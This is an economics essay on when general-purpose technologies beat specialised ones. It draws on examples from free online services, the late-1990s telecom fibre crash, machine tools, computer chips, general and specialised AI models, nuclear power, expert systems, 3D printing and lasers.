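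Even the total benefit of free services is hard to measure, because users pay no price that would indicate it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up such services. In one experiment, Facebook users chose between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in return for a sum that varied from person to person. The researchers carried out the choices of one in every 200 participants, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was about $5 a month in 2016, roughly a tenth of that year's median valuation.

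The researchers also asked about whole categories of service, this time without carrying out anyone's choice.

| Service | Median amount people would accept to go without it for a year, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Digital maps | $3,648 |
| Online video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Online music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

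The uses rank very differently by revenue. Social media is near the bottom of the table but now brings in about 40 per cent of US internet advertising revenue, while email, near the top, earns comparatively little. People spend hours scrolling through social media, which leaves plenty of room for advertisements, but someone reading a colleague's email wants to answer it and move on.

There are three reasons not to take the dollar amounts literally. The eight medians add up to about $32,000, roughly what the median American earned in a year. People can ask for that much to give the services up, but sellers couldn't collect it because people couldn't pay it. Adding the medians is also dubious, because losing email is much worse for someone who has already lost messaging. And many people need search and email for their jobs, so part of the amount they report may be compensation for being the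 only person in the office without them.

Habit can also raise the answers. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks, and afterwards they valued it less. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) raised a more awkward problem in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. American students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month if other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For them, much of TikTok's apparent value came from not missing out on what others were using. This is probably much less of a problem for maps or search, which are useful even if nobody else has them. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence for any particular total than for the claim that some free services are worth far more than they earn.

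### The telecom crash

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent more than $100 billion laying fibre-optic cable across the United States, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025). They expected demand for the internet to grow very fast, and it did, but many of them still went bankrupt.

Odlyzko's December 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, compared the growth of long-distance fibre capacity in the United States with the growth of demand. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of fibre grew about fivefold, and new equipment that sent many colours of light down each fibre at once multiplied each fibre's capacity by about 100. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

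A fourfold rise sounds too small for traffic that was doubling every year, but at the end of 1997 the internet was only a tenth of the long-distance network. Voice calls took 45 per cent of the capacity and were growing by 10 per cent a year. Companies' private data lines took the other 45 per cent and were growing by 40 per cent. Over four years, total demand relative to 1997 comes to

$$0.10 \times 2^4 + 0.45 \times 1.4^4 + 0.45 \times 1.1^4 \approx 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0$$

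According to Odlyzko, the companies believed the internet was growing far faster than it was, and they wrongly applied that rate to the entire network. If internet traffic had doubled every three months, it alone would have needed more than 6,500 times the whole network's 1997 capacity by the end of 2001, so a 500-fold expansion looked cautious to anyone who believed that growth rate.

Some also believed that new capacity would create its own demand. In May 1998 JANET, the network for British universities, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and reported brisk use of the new line in a press release. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily records that traffic had risen by less than a third. Weekday use fell from nearly 60 per cent of the link's capacity to about 35 per cent.

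The spare capacity was a bigger problem because several companies had cables on the same routes. Once a cable is in the ground, carrying more traffic costs almost nothing, so a company with rivals will accept almost any price rather than leave its cable idle. A power company with spare generators in the daytime usually had no competitor's wires in the same street, so it could sell cheap power to factories without cutting the price of light.

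The backbone was also not a source of large revenues. Odlyzko calculated that carrying all US backbone traffic would have cost about $2 billion a year at 2002 prices, while businesses were paying about $15 billion for their internet connections. Most of the cost came from the lines and equipment that served individual customers at the edges of the network. He expected backbone transport to remain a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price.

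Global Crossing, which had built cables around the world, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, followed in July, after admitting to a huge accounting fraud. In 2001, Coffman and Odlyzko had thought supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years. On Odlyzko's later figures, internet traffic would have taken about eight more years to fill all the potential capacity, even doubling every year. Companies that had borrowed to build could not wait that long, because they had to pay interest.

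EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) distinguishes booms that end because the technology disappoints from those that end in a "profitability bust", in which the gains are real but investors can't collect enough of them. The telecom crash was mostly a profitability bust. Google and Facebook later earned enormous profits from advertising to people whose traffic ran over cheap fibre, but those profits went to their own shareholders rather than to the investors who had funded the fibre.

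Odlyzko was right about the volume of internet traffic when much of the industry was wrong, but he misjudged what it would consist of. In 2002 he expected people to download files rather than stream video, and he thought internet costs posed no threat to Blockbuster, the video-rental chain. Netflix began streaming films in 2007, Blockbuster went bankrupt in 2010, and video now makes up most internet traffic.

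## When one general tool beats many specialised ones

Phone calls, letters and films once had separate delivery systems, and the internet now carries all of them. General tools don't always replace specialised ones so completely. A laser maker can sell one design to hospitals, phone companies and the army, or develop a different laser for each, and a large enough customer can make its own. The choice affects market size because a specialised tool must earn back its cost from a single use. A use too small for that is served by a general tool or not at all.

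### Many users or large users

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the size of the market limits how far producers can specialise. Bresnahan and Gambardella (1998) found in *The division of inventive labor and the extent of the market* that who supplies a market depends on whether it is large because it has many kinds of user or because each user is large. Many kinds of user favour an independent supplier of a general tool, who can spread its development cost over all of them. Large users are more likely to have tools of their own, because a good fit is worth more to them and they can more easily cover the cost. Two markets with the same total spending can therefore have different kinds of supplier.

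Suppose a general tool costs 1,000 to develop and loses 10 per cent of each use's value because it fits no use perfectly. A specialised tool fits perfectly but costs 50, and every use needs its own. If there are $n$ uses, each worth $v$, the general tool gives a total gain of $0.9nv - 1000$ and the specialised tools give $n(v - 50)$. The general tool wins when

$$n\,(50 - 0.1v) > 1000$$

| Value of each use | Loss from poor fit | Cost of a specialised tool | Uses needed for the general tool to win |
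|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | more than 25 |
| 300 | 30 | 50 | more than 50 |
| 450 | 45 | 50 | more than 200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | the general tool never wins |

A use worth 1,000 gets its own tool however many other uses there are, because relying on the general tool would lose 100 through poor fit and save only 50. Nobody would build a specialised tool for a use worth 20, but once the general tool exists, that use gains 18 from it. A thousand such uses would together gain 18,000.

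In the example, customers' ability to build their own tools also limits what the general supplier can charge. A customer whose use is worth 100 will pay at most 40 for the general tool, because above that price building its own is a better deal. A customer whose use is worth 400 will pay at most 10. Large factories likewise paid low rates for electricity partly because they could generate their own. If large customers can build for themselves, a general supplier's revenue depends more on how many uses it reaches than on how valuable the biggest ones are.

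The figures so far leave out the cost of adapting the general tool to each use. If adapting it costs 30 per use, the general tool needs more than 100 uses worth 100 each to beat specialised tools, instead of 25, and uses worth less than about 33 are no longer worth serving. If adapting it costs 40, it never beats specialised tools for uses worth 100, however many there are.

Pillai and Kim measure this in *General Purpose Technologies, Specialization, and Output Growth*. They divide a common supplier's research cost by what the users would spend if each did the research alone, and look at how that ratio changes as users join. If it falls, some of the work is common to all the users, and in their model the users will eventually buy from a specialist supplier. In the example without adaptation, the ratio falls by about 1 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the number of users. With an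 adaptation cost of 30, the supplier can save at most 40 per cent of what the users would spend separately, however many there are.

*Specializing in Generality* (Conti, Gambardella and Novelli, 2019) is a statistical study of American laser companies from 1993 to 2001. During that period, some states introduced a regulation that made finished laser systems more expensive to produce, which gave companies there a reason to sell lasers to other manufacturers instead. Conti and colleagues predicted that the companies most likely to respond by developing more general lasers would be those whose potential buyers were spread evenly over many markets, and those with no finished-product business of their own. The results were consistent with both predictions. The study measured companies' strategies rather than sales, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much larger the market for a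 general laser was.

### How machine tools became a separate industry

In the early nineteenth century, large American textile mills and arms makers built much of their own machinery in workshops attached to the factory. Some of these workshops also took outside orders. The Lowell Machine Shop, which grew up around textile mills in Massachusetts, also built locomotives. In the 1850s, British visitors reported that American works made many kinds of products partly because demand for one product couldn't always keep a large works busy.

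The workshops made very different products with much the same operations. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles all needed metal parts to be milled, bored, ground and planed. The same technical problems came up each time, such as how to transmit power, reduce friction and stop metal from deforming in the heat. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, based his idea of technological convergence on this history. Mechanics who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to others, and some of the workshops became independent companies.

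Most of these companies made only a few types of machine, and often just one. A maker of milling machines, for example, specialised in that product but sold it to many kinds of customers. Railways helped companies specialise by making it cheaper to transport heavy machinery. Before about 1840, transport cost so much that each maker had to serve a small area and build whatever local customers wanted.

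New industries then benefited from tools that older industries had paid for. The first American bicycles were made in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1878. Toolmakers developed new lathes to shape bicycle hubs, and locomotive builders used them to make crankpins. Ball bearings for bicycles required very precise grinding, which the car industry soon needed too. After 1900 car makers bought 25 to 30 per cent of all machine tools. They could draw on existing tools and on people who knew how to improve them, though none of the earlier customers had planned for cars.

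General suppliers still had to adapt their products. The historian John K. Brown examined machine tools, locomotives and stationary steam engines from 1850 to 1925, and found that customers had enough influence over design to prevent full standardisation. Fully custom designs caused production problems, so builders compromised between standard and custom designs. In terms of the worked example, the cost of adaptation was well above zero but low enough for the independent toolmakers to survive.

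Pillai and Kim describe another case besides machine tools. In the early twentieth century, academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recognised that oil refineries, paper mills and food factories all relied on a few standard operations, such as distillation and evaporation. Engineering firms could then design plants for many industries.

### Whether computing is splitting up

The ordinary computer processor is perhaps the most successful general tool ever sold. Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that its advantage over specialised chips is disappearing. For decades, sales of processors paid for better processors, which attracted more buyers. A specialised chip could be much faster at one job, but designing it took money and time, and general processors soon caught up.

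How long a specialised chip stays ahead depends on how fast general processors improve. According to official American price data, their performance per dollar rose 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004, but less than 10 per cent a year after 2008. A specialised chip that starts out five times as fast loses its lead in about four years if general processors improve by 48 per cent a year, and in about 17 years if they improve by 10 per cent. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) reports Thompson and Spanuth's estimate that, for an application with a market of about 83,000 processors, a specialised chip had to be 100 times as fast to be worth developing in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast by 2008–2013. Rewriting software for the new chip also costs an estimated $11 per line of code, and a company that has paid for this has less reason to switch back.

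Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to divide into a fast lane of applications with their own specialised chips and a slow lane of applications that relied on general ones. Specialised chips suit calculations that are parallel, regular and low in precision. Applications without those features, or with too few users, would stay in the slow lane. Each customer who switched to specialised chips would also reduce the money available to improve general ones.

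The official price data probably exaggerate the slowdown. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel found in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the official index had begun to miss improvements in quality. They estimated that quality-adjusted processor prices fell by 42 per cent a year from 2009 to 2013, compared with 6 per cent in the official data. At that rate, a fivefold lead would last only about three years. However, some of the improvement came from adding processor cores to each chip, which helps only programs that can divide up their work.

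Computing has split since 2019, but into fewer pieces than Thompson and Spanuth suggested. Data centres now spend heavily on AI chips, most of them descended from graphics chips. These are more specialised than an ordinary processor, but they run nearly any neural network, whether it writes contracts or recognises tumours. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) makes a similar point about Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Thompson and Spanuth had used as an example of specialisation. Google designed the TPU for the dense arithmetic that most AI models share, so it could remain useful as the models changed. A chip built around one model's exact method would be obsolete if a better method came along.

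Thompson and Spanuth also underestimated how easily an application could move from general-purpose to specialised chips. Translation and legal research had little in common as computer programs, and neither was an obvious candidate for its own chip. Once language models could do both tasks, the two ran on the same AI hardware. An application doesn't need enough demand to support its own chip if programmers can turn it into a problem that an existing chip handles well.

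The pattern within AI hardware fits Bresnahan and Gambardella's account better. Google and Amazon, which run enormous amounts of similar work, have designed their own chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends custom chips for large, stable workloads in the cloud, but predicts that no single design will win everywhere. It also notes that Tesla wound down Dojo, its AI supercomputer programme, in the summer of 2025. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) lists news reports that two start-ups, Untether AI and Esperanto, gave up making chips the same summer. Specialising evidently requires a large, steady workload as well as a good design.

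Thompson and Spanuth projected that sometime between 2026 and 2032 the market would support only one manufacturer of leading-edge chips. They offered this as a sign that existing trends couldn't continue, rather than as a forecast. TSMC, Samsung and Intel were all still producing advanced chips in 2026, although TSMC was far ahead.

AI may make specialised tools cheaper to build. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) predicts, with 65 per cent confidence, that companies using automated design will make the AI chips with the best performance per dollar. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly built specialised operating systems that outperformed general ones, but few were widely used because each cost too much to build. If automation cut the cost of a specialised tool in the worked example from 50 to 25, the general tool would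 need 67 uses worth 100 each to win, up from 25 uses. If the specialised tool cost 10, the general tool would never win. General AI could therefore weaken the market for other general tools, including general software.

### General and specialised AI models

A developer who wants an AI model for finance can train one from scratch on financial documents. A cheaper option is to fine-tune a general model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. The cheapest is to give a general model written instructions and the relevant documents.

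In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial information company, trained a specialised model, BloombergGPT, on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks, but within months researchers found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not designed for finance, did better on most of the tasks they compared. On one test of questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered 76 per cent correctly and BloombergGPT 43 per cent.

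A general model also outscored a specialised one on medical exam questions. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 86.5 per cent on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Late in 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2 per cent from GPT-4 using carefully chosen instructions and examples, with no additional training. Exam questions are a poor substitute for treating patients, but both scores come from the same kind of test.

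These tests compared small or older specialised models with the best general model of the time, so they don't prove that financial or medical data were useless. Much like a chip designer in 2000, Bloomberg paid once for an advantage in one field, and general models improved so fast that the advantage didn't last.

By 2025 developers could compare general and specialised versions of the same technology. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model adapted for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Engineers had written procedures for generating many programs, grouping them and choosing which to submit. At the 2024 contest the system scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. The later o3 model scored 395.64 on the same problems without those procedures, enough for a gold medal. It had learned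 to write its own simple checks. The procedures had helped o1 considerably, but o3 had much more training, and this general progress overtook them.

A similar change happened in mathematics contests. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 28 points out of 42. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and one solution took up to three days. A year later a version of Google's general Gemini model scored 35, a gold-medal result, working from the ordinary text within the contest's time limit. This model still had a little specialised help, as Google had given it additional training on mathematical problems and some general advice on approaching them.

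General and specialised models can work together in biology. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, which specialised biology models usually do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to their targets, and the news site UA.News put the success rate at about 11 per cent of designs. Specialised models still helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. A general model that plans the work and a specialised model that is very good at one step may make each other more valuable, in which case a company would pay for both.

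### The case for small models

Specialised models often compete on cost rather than quality. Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that software agents mostly do repetitive tasks, such as extracting a date or filling in a form, which don't need a large model. They estimated that a small model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run as a large one. After examining three open-source agents, they also estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the requests the agents make to large ones. They based this second estimate on the agents' designs and did not test it by replacing the models and measuring the results.

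A small specialised model saves money overall only if it handles enough requests. Suppose a large model costs 1 cent per request, a small one costs 0.05 cents, and fine-tuning and maintaining the small model costs $20,000 a year. The company saves 0.95 cents per request, so it needs about 2.1 million requests a year to break even. If both models become 90 per cent cheaper to run, it needs about 21 million. The steep fall in AI prices has therefore made general models more attractive for low-volume jobs, even when a small model would use far less computing.

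Many small models are also quite general. A company may choose one because it is cheap and good enough, without adapting it to a particular task. On OpenRouter, cheap models handled translation, legal work and many other tasks. Replacing a large general model with a small general one lowers the price per use, but it doesn't divide the market into specialised tools.

A product designed for one use can also turn out to be general, as Codex did. OpenAI didn't have to train a separate model for each new group of users, whereas a maker of traditional office software would have had to write a separate program for each.

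In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predicted that a few large companies would control foundation models, the large models that developers apply to many tasks, while newcomers would mostly build fine-tuned services on top. They thought the leaders would be protected by controlling things that are hard to copy, such as computing capacity, private data and feedback from millions of users. They didn't expect patents or secrecy to keep competitors out for long. In the machine-tool industry, general suppliers also sold to specialised producers, but there were hundreds of toolmakers rather than a few.

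### What it costs to reach small uses

A task may not be worth automating even if an AI model can do it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each cost $48,000 a year. Checking food quality makes up about 6 per cent of their work, so a camera system that took over all the checking would save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than such a system cost. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more loaves.

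The example comes from Maja Svanberg and colleagues' 2024 model of the cost of computer vision, which is software that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in the American economy that involve looking at things, asked people who do them how accurate a machine would have to be, and estimated the cost of building a system that accurate. Automation was cheaper than labour for only 23 per cent of this work, measured by wages. Even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

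The share rose to as much as 88 per cent if a supplier could serve an entire industry and charge a competitive price. One bakery can't pay for a $1 million system, but the yearly savings of 70 such bakeries would cover it. This is the strongest evidence here that general supply can make a market larger as well as cheaper to serve, because the tasks and the technology's capabilities stay the same and only the number of customers sharing the cost changes.

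However, the estimates are now dated because they assumed that a company had to collect labelled pictures and train a model for each task. Many current general models accept images directly, so a baker could describe a bad batch of flour in a sentence and attach a few photographs. This should have made many more small uses worthwhile, but adaptation still costs money because someone has to install the camera, connect it to the bakery's other equipment and check for mistakes. If adopting AI is like installing business software around 2000, when most of the cost was for redesigning work and training people, most of the cost would remain even if the model were free.

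Small firms also find it harder to benefit from the saving. If five bakers each save 6 per cent of their working time on inspection, they free up less than a third of one job. The bakery can't cut a whole position, so it gains only if the bakers have something useful to do with the time. A small business may therefore prefer a general assistant that saves a little time on ordering, bookkeeping and inspection, even if a specialised system would do each task better.

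### One system or many services

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by the engineer Eric Drexler, proposed that very advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as interpreting a request, suggesting a plan or testing a system. Many researchers had imagined a single agent that could do everything and improve itself. Drexler thought the services together could do whatever such an agent could. Separate companies might supply them, and developing a new service would itself be a service. He considered this arrangement safer and closer to how engineers already built software.

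Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected separate services to come first, but he thought a unified agent would outperform a collection of them at most tasks once someone could build it. He based this on the history of deep learning. In image recognition and language processing, engineers used to divide a problem into stages and write a program for each, but a single network trained on the whole problem did better. Another critic added that many tasks don't divide neatly, and that services that all need the same broad understanding of the world might as well share it.

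The economist Robin Hanson replied in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that people have often overestimated the advantages of large, integrated units. Karl Marx, for example, expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, and inexperienced programmers expect large programs to work without much internal structure. Research on firms suggests that a company does better to keep a task in-house when the task needs close coordination with the rest of the business or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, smaller units tend to be more efficient. Hanson saw no reason to think AI would be different, and noted that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had plenty of internal structure.

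Shah's prediction has held up well for the models themselves. Drexler's examples of existing services included translation, image recognition and speech recognition. In 2019 these usually ran on separate models, but by 2024 a single model could do all three. In the programming and mathematics contests, general models also overtook systems whose designers had divided up the problem by hand, which further supports Shah's prediction.

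Drexler's picture describes the products built around the models better than it describes the models themselves. A coding agent searches files, runs programs and calls testing tools that other people wrote. GPT-6.2 similarly needed specialised biology models in the protein work. A business may also buy its AI through an application company that rents a model from one supplier and computers from another. These divisions have persisted even as the models have become much more capable, which supports Hanson's view that integration has limits. This is weaker evidence about much more advanced systems, which might be able to do more of the tools' work themselves.

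Hanson's comparison with firms also leaves out an important reason for combining tasks. A firm usually combines two activities because they need coordinating. Translating a menu and debugging a payroll program need no coordination, but one model can do both because much of the same training helps with each. Machine-tool makers served both gun and bicycle factories for a similar reason. Sharing development can produce a very general model while thousands of separate companies still decide how to use it.

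## Technologies that stayed narrow and the problem of studying only successes

Historians study machine tools, electricity, computers and the internet because all of them succeeded. These histories can show how a technology spread from one use to many, but not how often promising technologies do so, because the ones that failed to spread are left out. Rosenberg, whose examples are all major successes, acknowledges that "the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail".

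Suppose 100 technologies look promising and five become general-purpose. All five began with a narrow use, became cheaper and attracted excited forecasts, but so did 60 of the other 95. Someone who studies only the five successes will find this pattern every time. Yet a new technology that shows the pattern has only a 5 in 65 chance, or about 8 per cent, of becoming general-purpose.

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology makes the problem worse, because a list based on it can contain only successes. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey) lists six characteristics of such a technology, including a wide array of applications. It notes that hydrogen fuel cells have many of the right features but have never been efficient enough for wide adoption, so they don't qualify. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and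 colleagues, 2025) adapts a list of this kind, with 16 entries from the domestication of plants to the internet.

Technologies that stayed narrower than people expected are a useful check. Civilian nuclear power, expert systems and 3D printing all attracted ambitious forecasts.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | US Atomic Energy Commission: 40 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 1980, and half of the country's electricity by 2000 | about 52 gigawatts in 1980, but only 20% of electricity in 2000 |
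| Early 1970s | The same commission: about 1,000 American reactors by 2000 | just over 100 |
| 1981 | Planners of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project: translation between Japanese and English with 90% accuracy within about ten years | the main project ended in 1992 without a commercial success |
| 2013 | Wohlers Associates, a consultancy: worldwide 3D-printing revenue of $10.8 billion in 2021 | about $15.2 billion |
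| 2014 | Wohlers Associates: more than $21 billion in 2020 | about $12.8 billion |

### Nuclear power became more expensive

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Governments also hoped to use nuclear energy in aircraft and merchant ships, and to dig harbours with nuclear explosions. The United States spent about $1 billion on nuclear aircraft before cancelling the programme in 1961. The *Savannah*, an American nuclear cargo ship, sailed for less than ten years because oil-burning ships were cheaper to run. Navies adopted reactors for submarines because they highly valued being able to stay underwater for months.

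Early progress was misleading for power stations. The 1962 forecast was slightly too low for 1980, so anyone checking it that year would have had good reason to trust its figures for later years. But costs were rising. The US Congressional Budget Office reported in 2008 that 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 had cost, on average, about three times their owners' first estimates, excluding interest.

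The cost formula for electric power shows why this mattered. Suppose a reactor's capital costs $80 a year per kilowatt, its load factor is 60 per cent, and fuel and other running expenses come to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity then costs about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the capital cost triples, the electricity costs about 5.6 cents, and even free fuel and labour would only bring that down to 4.6 cents.

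Nuclear power therefore failed to spread mainly because of its price. Reactors and coal plants supply the same electricity, so only a lower price could have given customers new uses for it. Slower growth in electricity demand after 1973 and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 also hurt the industry, and American power companies cancelled more than 100 planned reactors. Poor fit mattered more outside power stations, because a reactor needs heavy shielding and a specialised crew, which a cargo ship can rarely justify.

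Even so, the market for nuclear power is large. Reactors generated about 2,700 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, around 9 per cent of the world's electricity. At an assumed wholesale price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity was worth about $160 billion. Nuclear power fell far short of the forecasts and has essentially one civilian use, but it still earns more than many technologies with hundreds of uses.

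### Expert systems were hard to keep running

An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules, which programmers usually write after interviewing a specialist. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended treatments for infections. In one test, outside experts rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's own specialists, but doctors never used it in routine care.

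XCON was much more successful commercially. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, began using it in 1980 to check that customers' orders included all the right parts. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Other companies rushed to build similar systems. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, though that figure also covers robots, vision systems and specialised hardware.

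In 1995 the information systems researcher Grandon Gill published a study of commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, only about a third were still thriving. Most of the others had faltered because users hadn't accepted them, the developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than because they had failed technically or lost money. This is good evidence that co-invention was the main obstacle, because the systems had already got past the experimental stage.

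The rules also had little value outside the job they were written for. XCON's thousands of rules about computer parts were no help to a bank or a hospital, and Digital's staff had to keep rewriting them as its products changed. Adapting an expert system to a new job cost almost as much as building a new specialised tool. By the late 1980s expert systems could run on cheaper, ordinary workstations, which ruined several makers of specialised AI computers, but someone still had to write and maintain the rules.

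Bekar and colleagues describe a 2003 growth model by Adriaan van Zon and co-authors in which a potential general-purpose technology fails if people don't develop enough supporting components for it. Most earlier models assumed that everyone recognised such a technology as soon as it arrived and could predict its lifetime value.

Today's language models need far less hand-written knowledge than earlier programs did, so one model can serve both a bank and a hospital. But the reasons Gill found for companies abandoning those earlier programs had little to do with how the programs worked. A company today can still lose the one employee who understands its AI system, or find that its staff prefer the old procedure.

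### Cheap 3D printers found few uses at home

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers from a digital design. In the early 2010s, enthusiasts expected households to print many things they would otherwise buy. Stratasys, a maker of industrial printers, bought the home-printer company MakerBot for about $400 million in shares in 2013 and wrote off about $100 million of that value within two years. A rival, 3D Systems, stopped making its home printer at the end of 2015.

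Home 3D printing had no equivalent of the spreadsheet, which gave office workers a reason to buy their own computers. Most households rarely need a new plastic part. When they do, they must find or draw a design, choose the right material and wait hours for the result, and a shop may sell a better part for a few dollars. Price was not the main obstacle, since a hobbyist could buy a usable printer for around $200 by 2018, compared with about $2,200 for MakerBot's leading model in 2012.

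In factories, 3D printing is limited by the kinds of products it suits. Suppose a mould costs $10,000 and then makes parts for 20 cents each, while a printer makes them for $5 each with no mould. Printing is cheaper for up to about 2,100 copies. If the cost of printing falls to $1 per part, the break-even point rises to 12,500 copies, but a manufacturer that needs a million will still use the mould. Printing therefore suits custom products, such as hearing-aid shells shaped to one person's ear, and spare parts that sell in small numbers.

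Wohlers Associates made its two forecasts a year apart, at the height of the excitement. The second was roughly double the first and proved much too high, while the first proved too low. The industry kept growing, so "narrow" describes its position so far rather than a permanent limit. Home 3D printing has also recovered, with better machines for hobbyists, and manufacturers shipped more than a million low-cost printers in the first quarter of 2025.

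### The laser has many uses and modest sales

A technology can also spread to many uses without earning much. Lasers repair detached retinas, cut cloth, read compact discs and carry telephone calls, though Bell Labs' lawyers at first saw no point in patenting the invention. Rosenberg also mentions a portable version that removes graffiti from statues. Trade estimates put worldwide sales of lasers themselves at roughly $15 billion to $20 billion a year in the early 2020s, about as much as Nvidia took in every two weeks in the autumn of 2026.

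Lasers have many uses, but each use brings in little revenue for laser makers. A supermarket scanner needs only one tiny laser, which costs very little and lasts for years, whereas a factory motor uses electricity for as long as it runs. New uses add much to a supplier's revenue only if each one requires a reasonable amount of the product at a reasonable price.

Laser sales also leave out most of what laser users earn. ASML, a Dutch company whose machines use laser light to print circuits on chips, had revenue of about €28 billion in 2024, probably more than the combined revenue of all the world's laser makers. A laser is essential to these machines but is only one of many expensive parts, so laser makers receive a small share of the value that depends on it.

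Lasers haven't had the economy-wide effects associated with general-purpose technologies either. They meet all six of Bekar and colleagues' criteria, but they fitted into the existing economy. A shop could install a laser scanner without changing its layout, whereas a factory owner had to rearrange the building to get the most from electric motors. Easy adoption evidently helps a technology spread but doesn't guarantee a large market.

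### One use can support a very large market

Narrow technologies with large markets are also common. Semaglutide and tirzepatide, the drugs sold under names such as Ozempic and Mounjaro, are used mainly to treat diabetes and obesity. Combined sales of the two drugs passed $40 billion in 2024, at least twice the sales of the laser industry. They are profitable despite their narrow use because millions of patients need them continuously and patents keep copies out of the largest markets.

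Cars are a much larger example. Americans bought about 16 million new cars and light trucks in 2024 at an average price of around $48,000, or roughly $770 billion in total. Nearly all of that spending was for one purpose, moving people and their belongings by road.

Commuting, shopping and holidays count as one use by the test proposed earlier, because most families use the same car for all three and so need only one purchase. Listing them separately would be like a seller of AI dividing coding into ten tasks. Bekar and colleagues nevertheless classify cars, railways and the printing press as general-purpose technologies. They offer one definition that requires many uses and a broader one that also admits a single generic use spread across most of the economy, and they prefer the broader one. A technology they call general-purpose therefore may not earn its revenue from many different uses.

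### Measuring generality with patents

If researchers could recognise a general technology early, the bias towards successes would matter less. One approach uses patent citations. A patent must cite the earlier inventions it builds on, so an invention that many fields cite may be unusually general. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, measure this as

$$G = 1 - \sum_{j} s_j^2$$

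where $s_j$ is the share of a patent's citations that come from field $j$. This is closely related to the effective number of uses, since $1/(1-G)$ gives an effective number of citing fields. If five fields each provide a fifth of the citations, $G$ is 0.8 and the effective number is 5.

Patents with few citations can look narrower than they are. A patent with two citations, each from a different field, has a $G$ of 0.5, even though two citations can't be spread more widely. Hall and Trajtenberg correct for this by multiplying $G$ by $N/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of citations. This raises the patent's score to 1, the maximum, but a score based on two citations is still extremely unreliable.

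One study of about three million American patents granted between 1967 and 1999 concentrated on the 780 with the most citations. Its measures gave contradictory results. Chemical patents looked the most general, partly because the US Patent Office divides chemistry into many classes, while some areas of physics have only one. Patents that took unusually long to be cited mostly belonged to older fields such as packaging.

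Hall and Trajtenberg then selected patents that scored in the top fifth on three measures: their own generality, the generality of the patents citing them, and the growth of their patent class. Twenty patents passed, and 18 concerned information and communication technology, especially software and internet commerce. The other two covered surgical sutures and a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment. These results are a plausible picture of the 1980s and 1990s, but the researchers already knew which technologies had succeeded when they judged the results.

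Patents typically take about six years to collect half of their citations, so recent ones look less general than they may turn out to be. This delay is a serious problem for forecasting. Companies also patent for strategic reasons. Semiconductor firms, for example, built up large patent collections to defend themselves against lawsuits.

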